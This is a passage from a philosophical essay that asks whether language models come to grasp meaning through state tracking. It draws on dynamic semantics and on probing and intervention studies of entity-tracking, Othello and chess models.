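*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) classifies state-tracking tasks more finely, by how a program changes a variable. A program may set a value once, overwrite it, update it by a calculation on itself (x = x + 5), or exchange it with another variable. An idealised transformer with logarithmic precision can handle the first three at any length but, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, it cannot handle unrestricted exchanges. In tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models all did well on the first two kinds of change, but fell to chance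 on self-updates and exchanges somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The theoretical limit alone cannot explain the failure on self-updates, because the idealised transformer can express a solution. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) similarly finds that what transformers can express does not predict which tasks they learn to carry over to longer inputs.

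A network can get the state right without updating it at each token. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that the language models it studied retrieved and combined the relevant information at the last token, rather than building up the state as they processed the text. These models still computed the state, though their computation did not follow the order of events in the text.

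If some networks compute the board and others only store the moves, finding the board in an easily extracted form is evidence that a given network computes it.

### How can a deduction be informative?

Philosophers of logic have a similar problem. The conclusion of a valid argument is in some sense contained in its premises, yet people learn things from proofs that they did not know. For example, the clues in a Sudoku puzzle allow only one solution. If information is measured by how many possibilities a statement excludes, anyone who has read the clues already has all the information in the solution, and solving the puzzle adds none.

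The logician Hintikka distinguished two measures of information in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*. They differ over possibilities that seem open but that inference can rule out. *Surface information* includes these possibilities until someone rules them out, while *depth information* excludes them from the start. Solving the Sudoku therefore increases surface information but leaves depth information unchanged. Shannon's measure resembles depth information, and usable information resembles surface information.

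Critics answer that Hintikka's measure covers only a restricted set of deductions and so does not solve the general problem. A later approach grades inferences by how deeply they rely on temporary assumptions, such as supposing that a cell contains a 7 to see what follows. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) defends such a view. On this view, deduction is "informative, albeit non-empirical", and real reasoners approach the ideal one as their computing resources grow. Xu and colleagues do something similar when they enlarge the family V until it contains every method.

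### The objector's answer

An objector can accept that the board is hard to compute, that the network has learned to compute it, and that the network's predictions depend on the result, and still object that this is only a computation over form. Suppose a network learned to compute whether a novel contains an odd or even number of commas. Its predictions could depend on the result, and no linear reader could get the result from the text, but the result would have nothing to do with what the novel is about.

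The work on state tracking helps the objector here. Merrill and colleagues trained their networks on bare symbols for the 60 even permutations of five objects. The networks had only a multiplication table to learn, with no balls or chess pieces to track. A story about people trading coins can have the same structure and be just as hard to track, so the difficulty of computing a state cannot be what makes it about coins rather than symbols. The comparison with deduction supports the same conclusion, since a reasoner can learn something from a deduction without gaining access to anything beyond the premises.

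I think this answer succeeds against a strong version of the reply, which holds that computing the state is enough to show a grasp of meaning. But it does not support the objection's suggestion that the finding is trivial, or show that the computation is irrelevant to meaning. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) points out that phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann" resemble the permutation problem, because each "the … of" maps one set of possible people to another. A reader who could not combine these mappings would not understand the phrase, even if they knew Ann well.

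## The case that tracking a discourse is part of meaning

The second main reply to the objection concerns what a model computes, not how hard the computation is. According to this reply, keeping track of who is where and who has what is already part of understanding a story. The reply draws on dynamic semantics, a family of theories in linguistics and philosophy that explain meaning through the change a sentence makes to a *discourse state*, the record of what a conversation or text has established so far. If these theories are right, the objection's third premise is doubtful, because a state that the preceding text determines may be exactly what a theory of meaning describes.

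### Ruling out possibilities

The simplest model of a discourse state is the set of situations that are still possible given what has been said. It goes back to Robert Stalnaker's work in the 1970s on how assertions change what the people in a conversation take for granted. Suppose the only facts that matter are whether a key is in a box and whether the box is locked. That gives four possible situations, and two sentences can reduce them to one.

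| Situation | At the start | After "The key is in the box" | After "The box is unlocked or the key is not in it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the box, box locked | open | open | ruled out |
| Key in the box, box unlocked | open | open | open |
| Key elsewhere, box locked | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| Key elsewhere, box unlocked | open | ruled out | ruled out |

Each sentence removes the situations in which it is false. If c is the state before sentence S, and ⟦S⟧ is the set of situations in which S is true, the new state is their overlap:

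c[S] = c ∩ ⟦S⟧

The second sentence alone would rule out only one of the four situations, but when it follows the first, it implies that the box is unlocked, which neither sentence states.

As Stokhof explains in *Arguing About Dynamic Meaning* (2014), Stalnaker gives an assertion a static content, a set of possible worlds, and treats this change in context as an effect of using the assertion rather than as its meaning. The key example fits that view, because its two sentences could come in either order and repeating one would change nothing. Rothschild and Yalcin, whose work Stokhof summarises, call a system static if order and repetition never make a difference.

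They don't hold for every sentence. Someone looking for the key can say that it might be in the box and then, after checking, that it isn't. In the opposite order, the two remarks clash. Frank Veltman's update semantics treats "might" as a test on the whole state. "The key might be in the box" leaves the state unchanged if the key is in the box in at least one open situation, and otherwise empties it. This test can't be run on one situation at a time, because its result depends on which situations are open together. For Veltman, knowing what a sentence means is knowing how it would change the information of anyone who accepted it.

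### Pronouns and a missing marble

Pronouns give another reason to think that a discourse state is more than a set of open situations. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1991), in *Dynamic Predicate Logic*, start from the text "A man walks in the park. He whistles." Translating it into standard logic one sentence at a time gives

∃x[man(x) ∧ walk_in_the_park(x)] ∧ whistle(x)

The last x is outside the scope of ∃x, so nothing connects the whistler to the man in the park. Extending the quantifier's scope over both sentences fixes this, but then the translation of the first sentence no longer appears as a unit within the translation of the text.

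Groenendijk and Stokhof keep the formula and change what it means. They borrow from the semantics of programming languages, where the meaning of a program can be a relation between machine states. In their system, a sentence's meaning is a set of pairs ⟨g, h⟩. Here g says which individual each variable stands for before the sentence, and h gives a possible arrangement afterwards. An existential sentence resets its variable:

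⟦∃xPx⟧ = {⟨g, h⟩ | h[x]g and h(x) ∈ F(P)}

The condition h[x]g means that h differs from g at most in the value of x, and F(P) is the set of individuals with property P. A simple formula such as whistle(x) changes nothing. It lets an arrangement through if x whistles and blocks it otherwise. A text runs its sentences in sequence, so the output of one is the input of the next:

⟦φ ∧ ψ⟧ = {⟨g, h⟩ | for some k, ⟨g, k⟩ ∈ ⟦φ⟧ and ⟨k, h⟩ ∈ ⟦ψ⟧}

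Suppose Bob and Carl are the only men walking in the park, and only Carl and Dev are whistling. After "A man walks in the park", x can be Bob or Carl, and "He whistles" then leaves only Carl. In the opposite order, "He whistles" tests whether the person x already stood for is whistling. If that was Dev, the test succeeds, and "A man walks in the park" then resets x, leaving two candidates, Bob and Carl, instead of one.

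Two examples from the linguist Barbara Partee support this point without formal logic. Groenendijk and Stokhof cite them from Irene Heim's 1982 dissertation, which Partee (2015) credits with solving several connected puzzles about pronouns and indefinite phrases. In both examples, a speaker has dropped ten marbles. If she says that she "found all of them, except for one", she can continue, "It is probably under the sofa." If she says that she "found only nine of them", the same continuation sounds wrong, even though the listener may know which marble she means.

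Both openings are true in exactly the same situations, so the key-and-box kind of state cannot distinguish them. But "it" can refer to the missing marble only after the first. A discourse state that predicts which continuations are acceptable therefore has to record which individuals the text has introduced, as well as what would make the text true. A language model learns by predicting continuations, so its training could reward it for tracking this difference.

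### Which theories need a representation

Semanticists disagree about where to put the difference between the two marble openings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* recounts, Hans Kamp and Irene Heim independently developed very similar theories in the early 1980s. Both place it in a level of representation between the sentence and its meaning. For Kamp, the text about the man in the park produces a structure listing one individual and three conditions on it:

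[x] [man(x), walk_in_the_park(x), whistle(x)]

Heim uses "files" instead of Kamp's structures. The missing marble gets an entry in the record after one opening but not the other, although both records have the same truth conditions.

| Theory | What a sentence contributes | Intermediate level of representation? |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker | A set of possible worlds, which changes the context when someone asserts it | No |
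| Kamp's discourse representation theory | Additions to a structure of individuals and conditions | Yes |
| Heim's file change semantics | A function from files to files | Yes |
| Veltman's update semantics | An operation on information states | No |
| Groenendijk and Stokhof's dynamic predicate logic | A relation between assignments of individuals to variables | No |

Groenendijk and Stokhof think the marbles show only that there is more to meaning than truth conditions. They argue that with a richer notion of meaning, the theory can do without the extra level. They allow that people may represent meanings in their heads, but reject the claim that semantics *needs* such representations to explain the linguistic facts. They reserve the word "mentalist" for people who make that claim.

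This difference affects how to interpret a probe. In Kamp's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a hearer builds a mental representation as the discourse unfolds, and each new sentence adds to it. If a probe found a list of individuals and their properties inside a network, it would have found what the theory posits. For Groenendijk and Stokhof, the list would show how the network stores its results, and the evidence about meaning would be whether the network gets from each state to the right next one.

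### How this bears on the objection

If a sentence's meaning is a function from states to states, then the state after n sentences is

sₙ = ⟦Sₙ⟧(sₙ₋₁)

This works like the update rule in Othello. The starting state and the sentences determine the result for any reader, human or artificial. Calling the result "a function of the discourse" therefore restates the theory and gives no reason to think the result is unrelated to meaning. On this theory, a system that computed the right next state from every earlier state would have computed what the sentence means.

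Someone who prefers static meanings can accept most of this. If c contains every possible situation, then c ∩ ⟦S⟧ is ⟦S⟧. So a reader who starts with every possibility open and updates correctly has also worked out the sentence's static content. The reply does not depend on whether the change belongs to the sentence's meaning or to its use.

The dynamic theories also give a principled reason, which the argument from difficulty lacked, for treating the location of a key differently from whether a novel has an odd or even number of commas. Only the key's location bears on what the novel has established about its characters, so only it is part of the discourse state.

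English also differs from Othello in that linguists have not fully written down its update rule, while Othello's takes a few lines of code. Dynamic predicate logic, like Kamp's theory, predicts that a pronoun cannot refer back to a phrase under "every" in an earlier sentence. Yet English speakers readily accept "Every player chooses a pawn. He puts it on square one," an example that Groenendijk and Stokhof themselves discuss. A model that handles such texts correctly has learned part of that rule, so it is misleading to suggest that the state could simply be read off the input.

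However, the reply suits stories better than board games. The theories in the table above are about sentences that describe a situation, such as "The key is in the box." C5 in an Othello transcript records a move, which changes the position but doesn't describe it.

### What the theories take for granted

An objector can turn dynamic semantics to their own use, because much of what people ordinarily call meaning enters these theories as an assumption.

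Kamp's theory has two steps. A reader first builds a structure from the text. That structure is then true if it can be fitted into a model, which supplies a set of individuals and the facts about them. Stokhof points out that, strictly speaking, only the second step is semantic interpretation. Heim likewise assigns truth conditions to files, and to sentences only indirectly, through the files they change. Landman (1984) argues that people's representations get a semantics because people, so to speak, compare them with the world. An objector could therefore accept that a network builds something like Kamp's structure for the man in the park but insist that it has completed only the first step.

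This difficulty remains even without the level of representation. The definitions of dynamic predicate logic use a set of individuals and the function F, which specifies who whistles and who walks, and the theorist supplies both. The formalism does not explain why a particular reader's variable stands for a man in a park rather than something else that fits the same pattern. Accounts of perception also face the problem of what connects an internal state to the world, and dynamic semantics was not designed to solve it.

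The starting state is also missing from the text. The key example began with four open situations by stipulation. For a reader who already knows that the box is locked, "The key is in the box" leaves one situation, and "The box is unlocked or the key is not in it" then rules it out. The first reader learns from these two sentences that the box is unlocked, while the second learns that someone is mistaken. In conversation, people rely on unstated shared assumptions. This limits what a text-only model can work out, but it also creates a difficulty for the objection, since premise 1 then fails for most ordinary texts unless the background counts as part of the input.

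The largest assumption is that word meanings are already given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* says that dynamic predicate logic takes the meaning of "horse" as given and includes no substantial claim about what having the concept of a horse involves. A reader of "The blicket is in the dax. Ann moves it to the wug" can say where the blicket is without knowing what a blicket is. Bender and Koller's octopus fails because it lacks this kind of knowledge.

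So dynamic semantics supports the claim that a model which tracks a discourse does part of what understanding requires, but not the claim that it understands the discourse in full. The weaker claim is enough to refute premise 3 as stated, which counts everything the tokens determine as form rather than meaning.

### Beakers, rooms and a linear probe

Li, Nye and Andreas applied this theory to language models in 2021. They compared the states they were looking for to the simplest parts of Kamp's theory, and labelled each statement about a situation as true, false or unknown given the text so far. They used BART, with 139 million parameters, and T5, with 220 million. Both had learned from large collections of ordinary text, and the researchers trained them further on texts from Alchemy, which describe beakers of coloured liquid, or from TextWorld, which describe rooms and objects.

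In these models, an encoder reads the whole text and produces a vector for every token, and a decoder then writes the continuation. To recover a beaker's final contents from an Alchemy text, the researchers averaged the vectors over the beaker's opening description, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and gave the average to a linear probe. Those words describe the starting contents, so the probe could find the final contents in their vectors only if the encoder had included the effects of later instructions in them.

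| Percentage correct | Alchemy, whole state | Alchemy, single beakers | TextWorld, whole state | TextWorld, single entities or pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 14.3 | 75.5 | 53.8 | 96.9 |
| T5 without the further training | 4.3 | 74.1 | 38.9 | 94.3 |
| Best network without pretraining on ordinary text | 1.5 | 62.8 | 14.4 | 81.2 |
| Best network with random weights | 0.4 | 64.9 | 11.3 | 74.5 |
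| Guessing that nothing changed | 0.0 | 62.7 | 9.7 | 74.1 |
| Guessing the most frequent final state | 0.0 | 32.4 | 1.8 | 81.8 |

The columns for single items make the models look better than they are. In TextWorld, always guessing the most frequent state gets 81.8% of the entities right. In Alchemy, the probe does only about eleven points better on T5 than on a network with random weights. The whole-state columns separate the networks more clearly, because one mistake about any item counts as a failure. Most of the advantage comes from pretraining on ordinary text, as a supporter of the reply would hope.

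The probe's errors are less encouraging. With BART, the probe was wrong about 13.3% of the beakers that no instruction had affected and 44.6% of those whose contents had changed. The overall error rate rose from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four. The probe was thus much better at recovering what the text stated than at recovering the instructions' consequences, which are what the dynamic account is about.

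Some of these errors may come from the probe. The researchers also trained a BART decoder to write out the final state from BART's vectors, and it got 53.5% of the Alchemy states completely right, against 7.6% for the linear probe. A decoder can do a good deal of computing itself, but the baseline with random weights scored 0%, so the decoder could not work out the state from the transcript alone. BART's vectors evidently made the state easier to extract, though not easy enough for a linear probe to recover most of it.

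In TextWorld, the game engine records every fact, including ones that the player has not discovered, so the researchers needed a way to decide which facts were still unknown. They trained another copy of BART to predict the facts from transcripts and marked a fact as unknown when this labeller's prediction had low confidence. They reasoned that someone who has played many games might rightly guess things about a new one. As a result, the target state partly reflects what a trained network would infer, as well as what the text establishes, and the labeller in effect supplied the starting state that the text leaves out.

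Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether the models relied on these vectors. They took two Alchemy texts that opened with the same description. One ended with an instruction to empty the first beaker, and the other ended with an instruction to empty the second beaker. They then replaced the first text's vectors for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding vectors from the second text. The description's wording was the same in both texts, so any effect had to come from what the encoder had added. No actual text produced the combined vectors, but if the vectors record the beakers' contents, the combination should represent both beakers as empty.

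With the combined vectors, 75.4% of the instructions T5 wrote were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% with the original vectors for the first text and 29.1% with those for the second. For BART, the corresponding figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%. This is good evidence that the vectors affect what the models write in the way that a discourse state should. The evidence comes from a version of Alchemy with template-generated instructions, and the researchers left open whether mistakes in a model's text come from mistakes in its state.

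Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, was more doubtful, and argued from such models' predictions that they either fail to capture the world state or fail to use it. A failure to use it would explain how a probe can succeed while the model's own text is wrong. The combined-vector experiment is evidence that the models make some use of the state, but about a quarter of T5's instructions still conflicted with it, so a weaker form of the doubt remains. Toshniwal then explored "baking in" state knowledge during training, which may improve a model but would not test Bender and Koller's claim about training on form alone.

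### Entity tracking in newer models

Later work is strong evidence that language models can follow a simple story. An earlier study had found robust entity tracking only in large models trained on a lot of code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested models on naturalistic narratives and found entity tracking in some with fewer than a billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, and the larger models did better than people. Both people and models got worse as the situations became more complex. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved explicit tracking but not implicit tracking. According to the paper, this suggests that base models already have the underlying capacity.

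The comparison with human readers somewhat weakens the objection. The narratives determined the correct answers for them too, yet we would not say that the readers' success showed only skill with form. An objector can reply, correctly, that people also know what the words mean, but this further knowledge does not make the tracking itself a matter of form.

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism behind this behaviour. To follow a story about several people, a model has to attach each property to the right person, which researchers call *binding*. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a small set of directions in the models' activity that mainly encodes the order in which items appear. Changing the activity along those directions changed which attribute the model assigned to which entity. The study covered only the prediction of attributes from entities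 and did not identify what produces the ordering information or which parts of the network use it.

A discourse state needs a label for each individual, but the label can be arbitrary. Dynamic predicate logic uses letters such as x, and nobody objects that x is only a letter. The state records the story by tracking which properties go with which label. An objector might cite this result as support because order of appearance is a fact about the string, but a state that uses that order for its labels can still record the story.

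A *propositional probe* tries to read those pairings directly, as complete statements about who has which property. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes an example from the 2024 work that introduced the method, in which a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, and a later sentence says that the person living in Canada is female. The discourse therefore pairs the CEO with female, while word association would follow the stereotype and pair the CEO with male. A model that stored only the concepts the text mentions, the possibility raised in the title of *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), would have nothing to link the CEO with the later sentence.

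The 2026 paper itself found a region of the models' activity that carries such pairings. The region's location varies between texts, but the mapping from one text's region to another's follows a consistent pattern. Its overall structure stayed intact when the researchers shuffled or removed parts of the discourse. They conclude that it could be used to monitor a model's internal world state.

None of this shows that models update a record sentence by sentence. If models generally work out the state only at the last token, as those in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* did, they don't fit Kamp's picture of a hearer who adds to a representation with each new sentence. But working out the state late is compatible with a theory on which a sentence's meaning is the function from one state to the next, since that theory requires the right state at each point in the text but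 doesn't specify when a reader must compute it.

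## What was found inside models trained on Othello and chess

In the story experiments, a linear probe recovered only part of the state. Board games allow a cleaner test, because a short program can compute the exact position after every move and generate as many games as training requires. Researchers can measure how easily a probe can read the board from a network and test what happens when they change the network's representation of it.

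### Learning legal moves

The Othello network that Li and colleagues built started with no information about the board. It had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can fill, and before training the token for C4 was no more closely related to the token for C5 than to the token for H8. The researchers trained one network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 games between human players. They gave each network partial games it had not seen and counted an error whenever its most probable next move was illegal. The error rate was 93.29% for an untrained network, 0.01% after training on the random games and 5.17% after training on the human games.

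Othello has far too many possible games for a network to store them all, but the researchers also tested for memorisation directly. They removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new network on 20 million of the others. Its error rate was 0.02%. A network that relied on stored transcripts would have had no match for a game beginning with C5. Some test positions may still have occurred in training, because different orders of play can lead to the same board. But the network receives only moves, so it could benefit from this overlap only by treating different transcripts as equivalent, which already requires something like a representation of the board.

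This control rules out a lookup table, which could predict well without representing the board. It is not evidence against the objection, because an objector expects the network to work out the board from the moves.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes misclassified when applied to the seventh of the network's eight layers.

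| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| Trained on human games | 23.8 | 11.4 |
| Trained on random games | 22.2 | 1.7 |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes do better than that on the network with random weights because its vectors still contain some information about which squares players have used. This network is the most important control for the objection, because a probe with unlimited capacity could recover the board from it as well as from the trained network. But the same kind of nonlinear probe was wrong on about a quarter of the squares with the random network and fewer than one in fifty with the trained one, so training had made the board much easier to extract.

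The linear probes were much less accurate. Their error rate was at least 20% at every layer, and training lowered it by only a few points. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

That left room for Mitchell's worry that the probe was computing the board itself. As she points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, only the probe was trained to predict the true board positions. The network with random weights partly answers this worry, because a probe that could work out the board from any record of the moves should have succeeded there too. But a trained network might store the moves in a form that a nonlinear probe could decode more easily. A linear probe is too weak to decode the moves and then work out which discs they flip.

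### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. After Black opens with C5, for example, the disc on D5 is black and it is White's turn, so the disc's label is "yours". If White replies with E6, the disc stays black but its label becomes "mine".

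With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. With black and white as the labels, linear probes reached only 75.0% and nonlinear ones 98.7%.

The exclusive-or problem explains why it matters whether discs are labelled by colour or by owner. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent, and let b be 1 if Black is to move and 0 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m and b are equal. If the network stores m and b as separate directions in its activity, a linear probe can read either one, but only a nonlinear probe can combine them to get the colour. So the nonlinear probe in the original experiment probably only had to combine ownership with whose turn it was, and the network had already worked out the effect of the captures.

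The relative labels also suit the game. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whichever colour those are, so a network that tracks "mine" and "yours" can apply the same rule on every turn. Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of labels as "projecting our preconceptions". A probe may therefore fail because the researchers chose unsuitable labels, even though the network has the information.

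The new labels did not make the task easier for a linear reader of the transcript. The four games used earlier to show that such a reader can fail all end with Black to move, so "black" and "mine" pick out the same discs and the proof still applies.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this on real games by measuring how much of the board a reader could predict without working out any flips. The reader knows whether each square has received a disc, which player placed it and how long ago. Garg calls the reader's accuracy the floor.

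| Accuracy (%) | Black, white or empty | Mine, theirs or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 46 | 46 |
| Floor: placement without flips | 80 | 81 |
| Linear probe on the network | 74 | 99 |
| Nonlinear probe on the network | 89 | 98 |

The floor is almost the same for both sets of labels, so the relabelling itself supplied almost none of the answer. The linear probe for black and white falls below the floor, so its 74% is no evidence that the network had computed any captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, which may be why the nonlinear black-and-white probe did worse than in the earlier studies, but the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 99% with the same amount of data. A floor that also estimated some of the flips would be higher, as Garg acknowledges,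 and less of the probe's accuracy could then be attributed to the network.

Nanda and colleagues also found signs of how the network computes the board state. Some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. After the first layer's attention heads have run, a linear probe can already do the easier task of telling empty squares from occupied ones, with 98.9% accuracy. Accuracy on the full board keeps rising over several more layers. Linear probes can also read which discs the latest move flipped, though neither the tokens nor the final board list those discs.

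Other networks of this kind also contain linear representations of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that earlier work found these representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and that they became stronger with depth. Researchers still study the original design, which has about 25 million parameters; *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for example, uses it to look for rule violations.

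### Boards that no game can reach

So far, every probe has recovered a board position that the transcript determines. After an intervention, the model's edited activity encodes a different position from the one the moves determine.

Li and colleagues tried this on 2,000 cases, changing one square in each. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's N most probable ones, and added the illegal moves it included to the legal moves it missed. Nanda and colleagues used the same measure on 1,000 cases. Instead of adjusting the activity step by step, they added a fixed direction for the chosen square, scaled by a constant α:

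x′ = x + αp

Here x is the network's activity and p is the direction the linear probe uses for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square. The researchers used p to change a disc's owner and to erase a disc.

| Intervention | Mean errors without the edit | Mean errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
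| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Every illegal move among the top N takes the place of a legal one, so each mistake counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means about six wrong moves in a hundred cases.

The unreachable boards matter most for the objection. If another legal game could lead to the edited board, an objector can say that the edit made the network's activity resemble its activity for that game, so the network was predicting what usually follows a different transcript. This explanation cannot apply to an unreachable board, because no legal transcript leads to it. The Gradient article gives the example of a board with two separate blocks of discs, which cannot arise because every new disc has to touch an existing one. Othello's rules still determine which moves would be legal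 on such a board, and the network's predictions matched them slightly better than on the reachable boards.

An objector can reply that a move's legality depends on lines of discs, and that many of the lines on an unreachable board also occur on reachable ones. The network may be applying what it learned about those lines to a new combination. That is probably true, but then the network has learned how discs on squares determine legal moves. Patterns in token order cannot be the whole explanation, since no legal sequence of tokens corresponds to the edited board. An objector who calls this knowledge of form needs a definition of form that covers more than tokens and their patterns.

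The interventions also help answer gjm's suggestion that editing the board might only amount to editing a list of legal moves. Nanda and colleagues add the same direction for a given square regardless of the rest of the position. Changing the owner of the disc on D5 might make C6 legal in one game and leave it illegal in another, depending on the surrounding discs. A fixed edit to a list of moves could not produce the right change in both games, so the later layers have to combine the edited disc with the others.

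Li and colleagues used interventions to find out which discs a prediction depends on. They changed each disc in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. For the network trained on random games, the discs that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. For the network trained on human games, many other discs also mattered, which makes sense because good players consider more than legality.

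The transcript still has some influence after an edit. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour at the fifth layer, but by the sixth layer the probe was reading the original colour again, so they repeated their edits. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. The network can still recover the true position from activity that the researchers have not changed, so the Gradient article goes too far in claiming that the later layers predict from the edited activity alone.

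### The end of the game

Before the middle of a game, a probe can usually read the full board at an earlier layer than the one where the network gets all the legal moves right. This order also counts against gjm's suggestion, since a board rebuilt from a list of legal moves should not appear before the list. From around move 30, however, Nanda and colleagues found that the legal moves sometimes come first, and more often as the game goes on. The probes also become less accurate towards the end.

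By then most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may have a shortcut that does not need the whole board. The researchers checked whether it needed only the discs that make each move legal, but the network still sometimes computed the moves before those discs. Even so, editing the board late in the game changed the predictions as expected, with mean errors of 0.112 against 1.988 without the edit. The network seems to use the board alongside some other method. Later studies have argued that the board comes from many local rules of thumb, and *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that Othello models which play legally do not draw on the board when they learn new tasks.

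### Seven models and a weaker kind of evidence

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, models that started from random weights had error rates of 35.6% to 73.6%. Earlier training on ordinary language often made performance worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 2.8% to 6.2% of their answers contained an error even after training on the full set.

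These results show that learning to play legally does not depend on one network design. Yuan and Søgaard also claim stronger evidence for the world-model hypothesis than earlier studies provided, but that claim is less convincing. They looked for a linear map to align one model's vectors with another's, instead of training probes to read the board. After the mapping, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%. They take this to show that different models learn similar features of the board.

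But two models that only stored the transcript might also have vectors that line up, because both received the same moves. A comparison with untrained networks would have helped to rule this out. The models in this test had also trained on only 20,000 games. After that much training, models still predicted illegal moves on random games about a quarter to two fifths of the time, so their similarity is poor evidence of an accurate board. The abstract gives a figure of up to 99% accuracy, but this does not appear in the table of similarities, which compares the models with each other, not with the board.

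In two example positions, the token vector closest to that of the predicted move belonged to an adjacent square. Li and colleagues had seen something similar when they plotted their probes' weights, which formed a distorted grid. No single transcript lists which squares are neighbours, so finding this layout is different in kind from finding the position after a given list of moves.

### Testing chess models without a probe

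Chess models can be tested for an internal board without a probe, which avoids the worry about probe power. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a model on 200,000 games in a notation that gives only each move's starting and ending squares. For example, "f1b5" moves whatever is on f1 to b5. They could stop a game halfway through a move, after "f1", and see which square the model predicted next. If f1 holds a bishop whose path is clear as far as a6, then e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6 are all legal. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the model had lost track of which piece was on f1.

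The test used 1,000 positions from deep into unseen chess games. The model predicted a legal ending square 97.7% of the time for the piece that had actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time for another piece that could have moved. The second figure may be lower because players rarely make pointless moves, so the test measures some knowledge of strategy as well as of the board. With 15,000 training games, the two figures fell to 74.0% and 65.5%.

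To test knowledge of piece locations separately from strategy, the researchers trained another version of the model on games in which 15% of the moves also named the piece. They could then enter the letter for a knight and see where the model placed one. It gave a correct square every time for the type of piece that moved next, and 99.6% of the time for other types. The piece names give the model some extra help in training, although standard chess notation also contains them. This method uses no probe, so a probe could not have computed the locations. But the test measures only predictions, so it cannot show how the model stores the position or rule out other ways of choosing the right square.

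### Reading and editing a chessboard

The Othello network trained on human games had a less accurate internal board than the one trained on random games, which raised the possibility that only artificial data produces an accurate board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset was too small, and trained two networks on 16 million human chess games. The networks read the games one character at a time in standard notation, which names the piece but usually leaves out its starting square, so a reader needs the position to know which knight has moved.

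The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn. Karvonen trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player, which gives 13 possibilities. Following Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen labelled the pieces "mine" or "yours" and used separate probes for White's and Black's turns. The probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for probes on a network of the same size with random weights. Training had thus made the board easier to extract in real games. Karvonen also found an estimate of the players' skill in the network, which the moves do not strictly determine.

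To intervene, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from the network's activity, without changing the transcript. Karvonen then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece.

| Legal moves of the 16-layer network (%) | On the original board | With the piece removed |
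|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| With the edit | 85.4 | 92.0 |

Without the edit, most of the moves that were illegal on the changed board were attempts to move the missing piece, so part of the improvement could come simply from the edit discouraging the network from moving it. But that cannot explain why the edited network's moves were legal more often on the changed board than on the original one. The difference was 6.6 percentage points, so at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only with the piece gone. An example is moving a queen to the square that a deleted pawn had occupied. The network was treating that square as empty, although according to the transcript, the pawn was still there.

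The edits were less precise than those in Othello. Removing one pawn made the network's representation of other pawns less distinct, and 8% of the moves were still illegal on the changed board. When Karvonen searched for a suitable edit strength in each position, the success rate rose to about 98%, so many of the failures may have come from the editing method rather than from the network's use of the board.

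## Whether a good predictor must encode the state

The Othello network trained on random games and Karvonen's chess networks all predict well, and probes can read an accurate board from each of them. According to the objection's second premise, this is because a good predictor has to encode the state. A theorem about formal languages supports part of this claim, but only for perfect predictors. Real networks are at best nearly perfect, and some that predict very well still fail tests of whether they track the state.

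### Histories with the same future

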